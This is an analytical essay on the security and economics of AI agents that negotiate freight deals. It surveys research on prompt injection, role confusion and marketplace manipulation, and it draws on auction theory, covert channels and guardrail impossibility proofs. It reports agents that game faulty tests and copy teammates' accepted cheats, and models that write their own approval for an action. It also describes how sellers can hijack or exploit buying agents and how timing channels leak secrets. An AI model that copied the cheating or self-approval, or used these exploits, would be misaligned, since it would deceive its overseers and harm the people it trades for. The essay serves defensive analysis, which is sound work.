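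The probe takes its measurement before the model starts its reply, so the score can't be a by-product of the decision to comply. The score also predicted success among requests presented in similar ways. Some presentations might still raise the score and separately make the model more compliant, so the experiment doesn't prove that role confusion accounts for the whole effect. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the measurements on larger ones.

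Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can recognize the request as a familiar kind of attack, or it can register that the text came from a web page and has no authority. Recognition fails when an attacker finds a new wording, but a model that reliably tracked the source could ignore the wording. They conclude that current defenses depend mostly on recognition, which would explain why models that do very well on fixed tests do badly against attackers who keep trying.

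*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each, and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Models have improved since then, but *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin et al., 2026) reports an automated attacker that succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra, where earlier automated attackers had scored zero.

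Role confusion can also cause trouble without an attacker. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real one. A freight agent that needs its owner's approval before signing could write its own approval. Keeping the signing permission outside the model, as the confined designs do, would protect against both this and injections.

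Ye and colleagues also suspect that text can influence a model without containing any instruction. For example, the enthusiastic tone of a shopping page might make an agent more likely to recommend the product. Their early tests suggest that a page can shift a model's trust or skepticism, but very little research exists on this. If they are right, there is no sharp boundary between injection and manipulation.

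### Manipulation in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of attack in a simulated market where some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The agents have five actions: searching, sending text, proposing an order, paying and receiving messages. Proposals and payments are typed, but text messages and businesses' descriptions of themselves are free text.

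Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. To the customer, a purchase that meets all these requirements is worth a fixed sum minus the price, and any other purchase is worth nothing. The shopping agents' task is therefore to find the cheapest business that offers everything on the customer's list.

In the manipulation tests, one business's description contained fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about its competitors, or one of two prompt injections. The researchers counted how many of three payments went to that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models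 were also particularly susceptible to fake awards and reviews.

Bansal and colleagues classify the awards and reviews as psychological manipulation, although by the definitions above they are lies. Their label makes sense in this market because a restaurant's awards have no effect on what the customer gains. An agent that chooses a restaurant because of its award is making a mistake even if the award is real. In an actual market, a good reputation is some evidence of quality, so an agent that ignored all such claims would lose useful information.

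The newer models had a weakness that a business could exploit without lying. When several businesses made proposals, every model chose the first one it received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which Bansal and colleagues say was larger than that of any other factor they measured. A carrier could benefit from this by being the first to send a truthful but mediocre quote.

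Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced the customers' total gain, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning. They suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted the first offer they received. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare more offers before accepting one.

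### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from an accurate record of what other agents did. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The honest options were to submit a correct program and fail the test, or to report the fault. Agents could also cheat by writing code specifically to pass the test, which their instructions forbade.

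Only 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nobody sent them commands, lies or hidden instructions, and the file correctly recorded what the check had accepted.

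Vaid suggests two explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, or the agent may learn a working method from the cheat. The experiments support both. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated.

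Even telling agents how the check worked affected how often they cheated. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In teams that had an empty file and weren't told this, 4 of 68 did.

To find out how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Vaid programmed one agent in each network to cheat in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% at the end. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had been marked as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

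The spread of cheating had limits. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. This difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this may not be true of Claude models in general.

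Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents were also teammates, unlike a buyer and a carrier. The closest equivalent in freight would be a marketplace that publishes completed deals. If some carriers had won business by promising trucks they didn't have, other carriers' agents might learn the trick from the list, but nobody has tested this.

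### Better models and human hesitation

Models have become harder to hijack, but they still differ widely. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most robust model and 8.5% against the least robust. Robustness depended more on the developer and the training method than on how good the model was at other tasks.

According to figures from Schneier on Security, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against its successor, Claude Opus 5, within a single year. The rate against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, was 16.5%.

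OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its attacks to train the company's main models. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection. But the two models were almost equal on the benchmark that Schneier on Security reported, which tests indirect injections hidden in material the agent reads. A carrier's contract is such material, so the second result is more relevant to the freight buyer.

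The results also depend on the attacker. On the same benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, while the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded against it within ten attempts 93.8% of the time. The two tests used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Training agents on more attacks doesn't always protect them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which such training made them easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

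People also receive instructions and other information through the same channel, as when an employee listens to both the boss and the customers. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan ask why a drive-through worker wouldn't hand over the contents of the cash drawer just because a customer added that to a burger order.

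They answer that people judge a request by its context. The worker considers who is asking and what is normal in the job, and can fall back on instinct, social norms and workplace procedures. People also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and think again, or ask the boss, when something feels wrong. The essay argues that language models reduce all this context to similarities between texts. They also tend to answer when they should express doubt, and they are trained for typical cases instead of the rare ones that matter for security.

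The comparison gives some reason for optimism. Like the model, the worker infers who has authority from many clues rather than checking a tag on each sentence. The model's inference is weaker mainly because all its clues are in the text, where an attacker can imitate them, while a customer at the window can't easily pass for the boss. Training also seems able to improve hesitation. Claude Opus 5.5 did roughly what the worker would do when it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. The essay attributes overconfidence to choices in training and says nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models. That fits poorly with its statement elsewhere that prompt injection is "an unsolvable problem".

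Human judgment is not a very high standard, though. The essay describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Long confidence tricks work because the swindler changes the context gradually, and a carrier's agent that exchanges hundreds of messages with a buyer could do the same.

For the drive-through, Schneier and Raghavan recommend an AI that handles only food orders and refers everything else to a manager. A freight buyer could likewise have its agent refer unusual messages to a manager, but the manager might take an hour to answer, which would give up much of the speed that makes agents attractive. A dishonest carrier could also set a deadline too short for the agent to ask anyone.

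## How much trade needs to say, and how much it reveals

A freight agent could accept only numbers instead of referring unusual messages to a manager, but it might then miss deals that need more explanation. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1940s, when they argued over how much people must tell each other for an economy to use its resources well.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, manufacturers should use less of it, and a higher price is enough to make them do so. They don't need to know which happened, or where. Hayek compared a producer who follows prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials, though he thought the resulting adjustments were probably never perfect.

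A carrier's cost of 1,000 euros can likewise reflect the price of diesel, a truck already near the dock and a driver who wants to get home, but the buyer needs only the number.

### Counting the numbers in a message

Leonid Hurwicz made this idea precise in 1960. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he defined a mechanism as a communication system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns those messages into an outcome. Economists could then compare mechanisms by how much each requires people to send.

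Hurwicz, and later Mount and Reiter, counted the independent numbers in a message. They showed that in classical economies, which exclude complications such as indivisible goods and savings from large-scale production, no mechanism can confirm that an allocation is efficient with fewer numbers than the price system uses. An allocation is efficient if no change could help one person without hurting another. Nisan and Segal (2006) report in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that Jordan later showed the price system is the only mechanism that uses so few numbers and leaves nobody worse off than without trade.

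Counting the numbers in a message is difficult because one number can encode two. For example, alternating the digits of a price of 1250 and an order for 0040 crates gives 10205400. The theorem excludes such tricks by requiring, roughly, that a small change in a message make only a small change in its meaning. Walker's *On the informational size of message spaces* showed that the result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he finds most appealing, and fails under others. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which uses the result to help explain why capitalism persists, calls it "a dimension-counting theorem".

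The theorem also assumes that someone already knows the right prices and announces them for everyone to accept, so it covers checking an allocation but not finding one. Real traders have to find the prices by exchanging messages. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) shows, in two settings, that traders who all report once, at the same time, need exponentially more communication to get close to an efficient outcome than traders who exchange messages over a modest number of rounds. A buyer may therefore have to choose between longer messages and more rounds, and every extra round gives a dishonest carrier another chance to cheat.

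### Three sealed bids

For a single shipment, one number from each carrier can be enough. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes a design that William Vickrey published in 1961. In the version for buying a service, each carrier sends a sealed bid, and the buyer hires the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid.

Suppose three carriers have costs of 1,000, 1,100 and 1,250 euros, and each bids its cost. The first carrier wins and receives the second-lowest bid, 1,100 euros. It gains 100 euros, and the buyer, who was willing to pay up to 1,500, gains 400. If bids are whole numbers from 0 to 2,047, each one takes 11 bits, so the buyer needs 33 bits to find the cheapest carrier.

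Honest bidding is best because a carrier's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it receives. Call the carrier's cost c and the lowest rival bid m. A winner gains m − c, so the carrier wants to win exactly when m is greater than c, and bidding c achieves this. If the carrier with costs of 1,000 bid 1,050, it would still receive 1,100. If it bid 1,150, it would lose a job that would have earned it a profit of 100 euros. If the carrier with costs of 1,100 bid 950 to win, it would receive 1,000 and lose 100 euros on the job.

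This reasoning needs several assumptions:

- **The carriers don't collude.** If the second carrier agreed to bid 1,400, the winner would receive 1,250, and the two could share the extra 150 euros.
- **The buyer follows the rules.** After opening the bids, it could invent a rival bid of 1,001 and save 99 euros.
- **Each carrier knows its own cost.** If the bids of others would change its estimate, for example because they know about a closed road, bidding its own estimate may no longer be best.
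- **The winner delivers.** A swindler with no truck has no costs, so it can underbid every honest carrier.
- **The auction stands alone.** A buyer who learns that a carrier's cost is 1,000 euros can use this in the next negotiation.

With only one carrier, there is no rival bid to set the price. In an example from the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Erika might sell her piano to Peter, but neither knows what it is worth to the other. Suppose they name prices at the same time and, if Peter's is higher, trade at the midpoint. Erika then has a reason to ask for more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter to offer less than it is worth to him. As a result, they will sometimes fail to trade even though both could have gained.

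If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best they can do is trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. This captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. For freight values between 800 and 1,600 euros, the required gap would be 200 euros, so a buyer with a limit of 1,500 and a carrier with costs of 1,400 would not trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary mechanism can do better in this case without an outside subsidy. This holds however long the two sides talk, because the theorem covers every possible exchange of messages. Evidence might help, since the theorem assumes that neither side can verify the other's value.

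### Loads that depend on each other

Trade can require far more communication when the value of one item depends on which others come with it. A carrier might charge 900 euros to take a load from Lille to Ghent and 900 to take another load back, but only 1,100 for both, because its truck wouldn't return empty. L loads make 2ᴸ − 1 possible bundles, which is three for two loads and more than a billion for 30.

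Nisan and Segal studied the sale of several different items to bidders who may value bundles in any way, as long as extra items never reduce a bundle's value. They proved that any method that always finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal a price for every bundle. Revealing these prices takes at least as much communication as fully describing one bidder's preferences, even if everyone is honest.

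Accepting a worse allocation doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. With two bidders, a seller can guarantee half the maximum value by selling everything as one bundle to the higher bidder. Guaranteeing more than half can require about 138 billion bits for 40 items, which Nisan and Segal equate to 164 years of typing. Software agents could send that much in under two and a half minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but 60 items could take nearly four years.

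These figures are for the worst case. Nisan and Segal also found probability distributions for which the average is exponential, but they don't claim that these are realistic. Some kinds of preferences are much easier to handle:

| Bidders' preferences | Numbers needed to find the best allocation of 40 items | What less communication can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Any | At least 1.1 trillion | Half the maximum value with two bidders, from one sale of the whole bundle |
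| Each further item adds no more value than it would have added earlier | At least 138 billion | Half the maximum value, from selling the items one at a time |
| All items are identical | At least 40 | Any chosen accuracy, with communication that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items |
| Items are substitutes, so a higher price for one never reduces demand for another | At least 40, and a manageable number is enough | No shortcut needed |

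Loads that combine into return trips fall in the first row. But a carrier that cares about only a few combinations can list them, so real freight may be much easier than the worst case.

Entering an auction under several names can also be profitable when the value of one item to a bidder depends on winning another. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two radio licenses, using an extension of Vickrey's design in which each winner pays what its presence costs the other bidders. One company would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single license. A rival values one license at $0.5 billion and both at $1 billion, so it should lose. If the rival enters under two names and each bids $2 billion for one license, it wins both and pays nothing, because removing either name alone would not let the remaining bidders get more value. An agent can often create a second identity more easily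 than a company can, so this weakness is serious for automated markets.

Nisan and Segal's theorem is about the amount of communication and by itself proves nothing about security. A recognizer can check a trillion prices one by one, though CBCL's templates can't add up a list of varying length. Even a one-sentence message can contain a prompt injection. The theorem does show that a buyer who caps message length may lose some gains from trade.

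### Confinement and noninterference

Even a short message can reveal a lot. A carrier's honest bid of 1,000 euros is a single number, but it reveals the carrier's most valuable secret. Programs can also leak secrets they were never supposed to send.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a buyer can use someone else's program without letting it pass the buyer's data to anyone else. For example, a buyer might give its customers' addresses to a route-planning service. If the routes are bad, the buyer has evidence for a complaint, but a leak of the addresses usually leaves no sign.

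Lampson listed several ways the service could leak the addresses. It could save them for its owner to collect, or encode them in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. It could even use a file it can only read. Some systems prevent anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it, so the service can signal one bit by holding the file open or closing it, and its owner can receive the bit by trying to write. The service could also vary how hard it makes the computer work while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, because nobody intended them for communication.

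Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published rules, and the service could refuse the job if it disagreed. The operating system would have to make the program's visible behavior match the customer's choices, for instance by slowing it down. Because this could be inefficient, he suggested that some customers might accept a small leak and only limit its rate.

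In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer defined a strict standard called noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other part later sees. For a system that doesn't act randomly, this means that for every possible history:

outputs to B(history) = outputs to B(history with A's actions removed)

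A bargaining agent can't keep its limit secret in this sense, because its replies must depend on the limit to be useful for bargaining. A buyer with a limit of 1,500 euros may accept an offer of 1,400, but one with a limit of 1,300 should refuse it. Lecture slides from Purdue University also suggest that noninterference may be too strong, and give encryption as an example. An encrypted message changes when the secret changes, even if nobody without the key can learn anything from it.

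### Eleven replies

If some leakage is unavoidable, the buyer can still try to limit it. Researchers in quantitative information flow measure leaks in bits. An agent that gives one of N possible answers leaks at most log₂ N bits, because N answers can sort the possible secrets into at most N groups. Seeing the answer makes an attacker at most N times as likely to guess the secret. For k such answers, the limit is k × log₂ N bits.

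If the service's bill can be any amount from €10.00 to €20.23 in whole cents, there are 1,024 possible bills, so one bill can leak up to 10 bits. This is consistent with Lampson's estimate that a suitably restricted bill could carry a few bits or tens of bits.

A yes-or-no reply leaks at most one bit, which sounds harmless. But eleven such replies can distinguish 2¹¹ = 2,048 possibilities. Suppose a carrier knows that the buyer's limit is a whole number of euros from 0 to 2,047, and the buyer truthfully answers whether it would pay each of these prices:

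| Price in euros | Reply | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Yes | 1,024 to 2,047 |
| 1,536 | No | 1,024 to 1,535 |
| 1,280 | Yes | 1,280 to 1,535 |
| 1,408 | Yes | 1,408 to 1,535 |
| 1,472 | Yes | 1,472 to 1,535 |
| 1,504 | No | 1,472 to 1,503 |
| 1,488 | Yes | 1,488 to 1,503 |
| 1,496 | Yes | 1,496 to 1,503 |
| 1,500 | Yes | 1,500 to 1,503 |
| 1,502 | No | 1,500 to 1,501 |
| 1,501 | No | 1,500 |

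The early replies are worth the most money. After five replies, the carrier knows the limit to within 64 euros and could safely quote 1,472 euros. The buyer therefore can't judge a leak only by its size in bits.

Changing what a reply commits each side to can help, even if the messages stay the same. If every question is a binding offer, the buyer's first yes closes the deal at 1,024 euros. A patient carrier could still start at 2,047 and come down one euro at a time until the buyer accepted 1,500, but that would take 548 offers. A buyer with rival quotes, or one who considers only three offers a day, would not wait that long.

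The buyer could also stop after three replies, which would leak at most three bits. But this limit has to cover all carriers together, because eleven carriers could each ask one question and compare answers. One carrier could do the same by using eleven names.

The sealed-bid auction protects the buyer's limit better. A price of 1,100 euros shows the carriers only that the limit is at least 1,100. But the buyer learns all three carriers' costs.

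### Side channels

These limits cover only the intended replies. Information can also leak through a side channel, such as the time a reply takes or the power a computer uses. Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* that a timing channel conveys information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

Suppose the buyer's agent answers every quote with "We will reply tomorrow." The text leaks log₂ 1 = 0 bits because there is only one possible answer. But if the agent answers immediately when a quote is above 1,500 euros and otherwise spends two seconds checking the dock schedule first, the carrier can tell from the delay which quotes are within the limit. Eleven quotes are again enough to find the limit. The calculation must therefore count every combination of reply and delay that the carrier can distinguish. A yes-or-no reply with 16 distinguishable delays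 has 32 possible outcomes and can leak five bits.

Random variation in the delays slows such a leak but doesn't necessarily stop it. Lampson pointed out that a program that has any effect on the system, however small, can use a suitable code to send data reliably through a noisy channel.

The agent could instead send all its replies at fixed times. In a 1975 response to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably, according to slides from Purdue University. This objection is stronger for programs that share a computer than for agents that exchange messages. Replying only at the start of each minute would delay a freight deal by less than a minute. But it wouldn't hide the agent's effect on a shared machine if the carrier could run a program there too.

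### Revealing only what a deal needs

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020) describes a broader approach, which uses technical tools to control precisely who learns what, so that people can use sensitive information with less risk of misuse. Drexler proposed the name "structured transparency". The paper doesn't present the tools as complete solutions, but it argues that they can give people better combinations of privacy and usefulness than they have had before.

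Secure multi-party computation, for example, lets several parties calculate a result from their secrets without showing the secrets to each other. The buyer and the carrier could use it to check whether the buyer's 1,500 is at least the carrier's cost of 1,000 and, if so, return the midpoint of 1,250 as the price. But even if the cryptography worked perfectly, the buyer could then work out the carrier's cost from the price, since 2 × 1,250 − 1,500 = 1,000.

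The two sides could instead ask only whether both would accept 1,250 euros. The answer leaks at most one bit, but they would miss a deal if the carrier's cost were 1,300. They also have to trust the software to calculate the agreed result, and either side can still enter a false number. With more than two parties, the protection may depend on how many of them collude.

A seller can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains why this may not be enough to sell an invention. The buyer has to think of every important question in advance. A buyer who wants a forklift might receive proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and then find that it has bought an elephant. Learning that the statement is true can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just knowing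 that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programs.

### NDAI agreements

A buyer wants to examine an inventor's idea before paying, but may not pay after seeing it. Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer designed to keep outsiders from reading or altering what is inside. The seller's agent shows the whole invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain. If both accept, the system releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

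In their model, an invention is worth ω to the buyer, while the seller can earn only a fraction α of that alone. Without protection, the seller reveals nothing. With perfect protection and perfect agents, the two sides split the gain equally, at a price of:

P = ω × (1 + α) / 2

If the invention is worth 1 million euros and the seller could earn 400,000 alone, the price is 700,000 and each side gains 300,000.

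No environment is perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several environments from different providers. Any k of them together could recover it, but fewer could not. If p is the chance of detecting one provider's breach and C is the penalty, the secret is safe up to a value of:

Φ = k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

With three colluding providers, a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of 1 million euros, Φ is about 2.9 million euros. The seller would reveal only part of an invention worth more than that.

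This formula assumes that the chances of detection are independent and that detecting one provider exposes the whole group. The paper's preceding step instead uses pᵏ as the chance of being caught, as if all three breaches had to be detected, which would make Φ only about 24,000 euros. The final formula makes more sense, but a flaw shared by all the environments could undermine it, because one undetected method of attack might then work on every provider.

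Both sides also have to trust their agents. The model gives the buyer's agent a maximum budget and lets the seller's agent reject low offers. In one example, where the most valuable possible invention is worth 1, the budget lets the buyer gain on average despite payment errors of up to nearly 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a budget.

These errors are random, but a dishonest seller could cause worse ones on purpose. The buyer's agent has to read the seller's description of the invention, which could include a prompt injection designed to make the agent offer its whole budget. The protected environment wouldn't prevent this, although the budget would still cap the loss.

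A prompt alone also can't establish whether a language model is running in a protected environment. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a study of this kind of negotiation, explains the scheme to the seller's model in ordinary text. An attacker could give the same text to a model on an unprotected computer, so other software has to verify the environment before the seller's agent receives the invention.

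## Does useful interaction force exploitable openness?

A buyer can confine the program that reads a contract, and an inventor can show an idea only inside a protected computer, but some agent still has to read what a stranger wrote and act on it. People disagree about whether that always gives the stranger a way to exploit the agent.

### An argument for yes

The argument for yes has four premises:

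1. Exchange pays only if the receiver's conduct depends on what it receives.
2. Larger gains require conduct that depends on messages in more varied ways.
3. If a receiver can use varied content, nobody can check all its possible responses in advance.
4. An able rival will find the responses that go wrong.

If all four are true, an agent must either give up the larger gains or accept a weakness that a rival will eventually find.

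This version of the argument is a reconstruction, but published work supports most of its parts. Hirshleifer states a version of the first premise in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971): "Information is of value only if it can affect action." Nisan and Segal's theorem is the closest support for the second premise, but it concerns message length more than message variety. Several authors defend versions of the third, using results about what no program can decide. Security researchers generally accept the fourth. Even *Gaming the Future*, a book by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann that argues for the opposite conclusion, advises readers to assume that someone will eventually exploit any exploitable flaw.

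Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, came close to arguing in full that useful interaction forces exploitable openness. He defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. A virus can spread as far as information can if users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and their computers can treat any information as a program, which is called general interpretation. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy, but he thought it unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. He also expected almost any system useful for science or software development to need general interpretation.

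He designed his experiments not to rely on programming errors. In 1983 he spent eight hours writing a virus for a shared Unix computer and, with permission, hid it in a new graphics program. In each of five trials he gained every permission on the system within an hour, once in under five minutes. The virus needed no flaw because each program ran with all the permissions of the person who started it. The experiment is therefore better evidence against ambient authority than against sharing.

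Cohen also didn't know whether a system more flexible than a fixed set of simple functions could be safe from infection. A system that can only display files is safe, but one that can run anything is not. Typed messages and capabilities are attempts to build something useful between these two extremes.

### Information that changes conduct

For an interaction to be useful, an agent's conduct almost certainly has to depend on the messages it receives. A buyer that did the same thing whatever quotes carriers sent would have no reason to read them. But the dependence can be small. For example, the buyer might only accept or refuse each quote, and use a payment service that never pays more than 1,500 euros.

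A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s suggests that dependence on messages need not be dangerous at all. It compares sources of information. Suppose someone could reproduce the signals of source B by adding random noise to those of source A. Blackwell proved that this is exactly the case in which every decision-maker, whatever their goals, can do at least as well with A as with B. No information at all is the noisiest source possible, so free information can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average:

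average over messages of [best expected result given the message] ≥ best expected result without a message

The reason is simple. The decision-maker can always ignore the message and do what it would have done anyway.

An ideal decision-maker knows how likely each message is in each situation, including how often this sender lies, and can do all the necessary calculations. Language models fall well short of this. A model may mistake a carrier's sentence for one from its owner because of role confusion, and it can't reliably ignore a sentence it has read.

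The theorem also assumes there is only one decision-maker, so nobody else changes their behavior because of what the decision-maker knows. Hirshleifer's article describes a market in which everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. The chance of a good harvest is 60%, and people can trade claims to next year's corn before they know the outcome. If only one person learns that the harvest will be good, they can sell their bad-harvest claims, which will soon be worthless, and buy enough good-harvest claims to have 333 units instead of 200.

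If everyone learns the same thing at once, prices adjust immediately and everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway. Hirshleifer concludes that this community should pay nothing for the forecast. The lone trader's profit came from whoever bought the worthless claims. Agents may therefore have a strong incentive to take in more information even when it adds nothing to their combined wealth. The result changes if people can also choose what to produce, because a public forecast then helps them invest in what they will need.

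Public information can even make everyone worse off. Suppose two carriers use different roads, and a storm is equally likely to close either one, costing the carrier that uses it 1,000 euros. The carriers could agree beforehand to share the loss, so that each loses 500 for certain. If a forecast reveals which road will close before they sign, the carrier on the other road has no reason to agree. Before the forecast, each carrier therefore faces an even chance of losing 1,000. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. A carrier can't avoid it by ignoring the forecast, because the other carrier will still read it.

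### Long messages and open-ended ones

Larger gains can require more communication without requiring more openness. In Nisan and Segal's worst cases, the bidders must communicate a trillion prices, but a program can handle them all by the same rule. Certificates let a buyer accept a complicated packing plan after a simple check.

Agents can also replace some rich messages with repeated narrow exchanges. A buyer might give small loads to twenty carriers for a year and record at its own dock which trucks arrive on time. It could then use those records to choose the best carrier for a valuable load, even though the carriers had sent it only prices and dates.

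This method is slow, and repetition adds risks. Eleven yes-or-no replies were enough to reveal the buyer's limit. A swindler could also deliver twenty loads honestly and steal the next one, so the buyer has to raise the value of the loads gradually.

Some gains do depend on information that nobody thought to list in advance. The contract's exception for fog is one example. The bug report is another, since the protected agent that received only each bug's location completed far fewer repairs. The second premise is true of trades like these, but not of every large gain.

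### Checking a response before it happens

The third premise draws on undecidability results. Cohen's proof about viruses shows how such results work. Suppose a perfect virus detector exists. An attacker can write a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector is wrong whichever answer it gives.

Cohen's proof requires that the attacker's program be able to run the detector and then take any action, and a price quote can do neither. Like Rice's theorem, the proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but still allows proofs about a program that someone built to be easy to check.

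Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* when a program can inspect a language model's output and block or pass it without ever making a mistake. If the model can produce every finite text, such a guard exists exactly when an algorithm can decide, for any text, whether it breaks the policy. A ban on certain phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action does not. Any guard that catches all such harmful programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

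Amer and colleagues point out that the mistakes, though infinitely many, can be extremely rare among the texts people actually produce, so they may be less serious in practice than they sound. If the outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard always exists in principle, though it may be impossible to find or too large to use.

The owner can often also check actions instead of texts. A monitor that can see and block each action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. For example, no general method can tell from a program's text whether it will ever try to pay an unapproved account, but the payment service can block the payment when the program attempts it, so the owner doesn't need to check every response in advance.

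Monitoring doesn't solve the problem when the harm depends on what a text means. The buyer wants its agent to sign contracts, and whether signing this one does harm depends on what the fog clause means and what the weather will be. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can classify the texts, no monitor can perfectly stop the bad ones from reaching a recipient. So the third premise fails for payments but remains a problem for judgments.

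### The NIST paper on guardrails

A NIST paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), seems to prove a much stronger result. Vassilev considers AI systems that accept text prompts and contain information their owners want to withhold, such as instructions for making a bomb. He concludes that any policy will let some prompts through, however the system is designed. In June 2026 NIST announced the result as proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

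The proof goes as follows:

1. Take the infinite set of prompts that a policy blocks, choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. The statement is true for infinitely many of these prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.
3. Suppose a checker could verify the statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all the prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt.
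4. This search program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n, it is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no such short program can output.

The contradiction shows that no sound checker can verify the statement once n is large enough. Gregory Chaitin published essentially this result in 1974 as a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

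But the statement is about how short a program can be and still output the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail will stop it. Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of something to check, but the proof uses the statement about length. Every prompt in the proof comes from a set that he defines as the prompts the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The proof therefore gives no reason to think that any prompt gets through.

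A quote reader that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 1,500 is a counterexample to the broad conclusion that useful interaction forces exploitable openness. It rejects all other messages, even though nobody can prove much about the shortest programs that would output them.

Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. One of its two cases counts a checker as limited because it doesn't verify a false statement, even though a good checker shouldn't.

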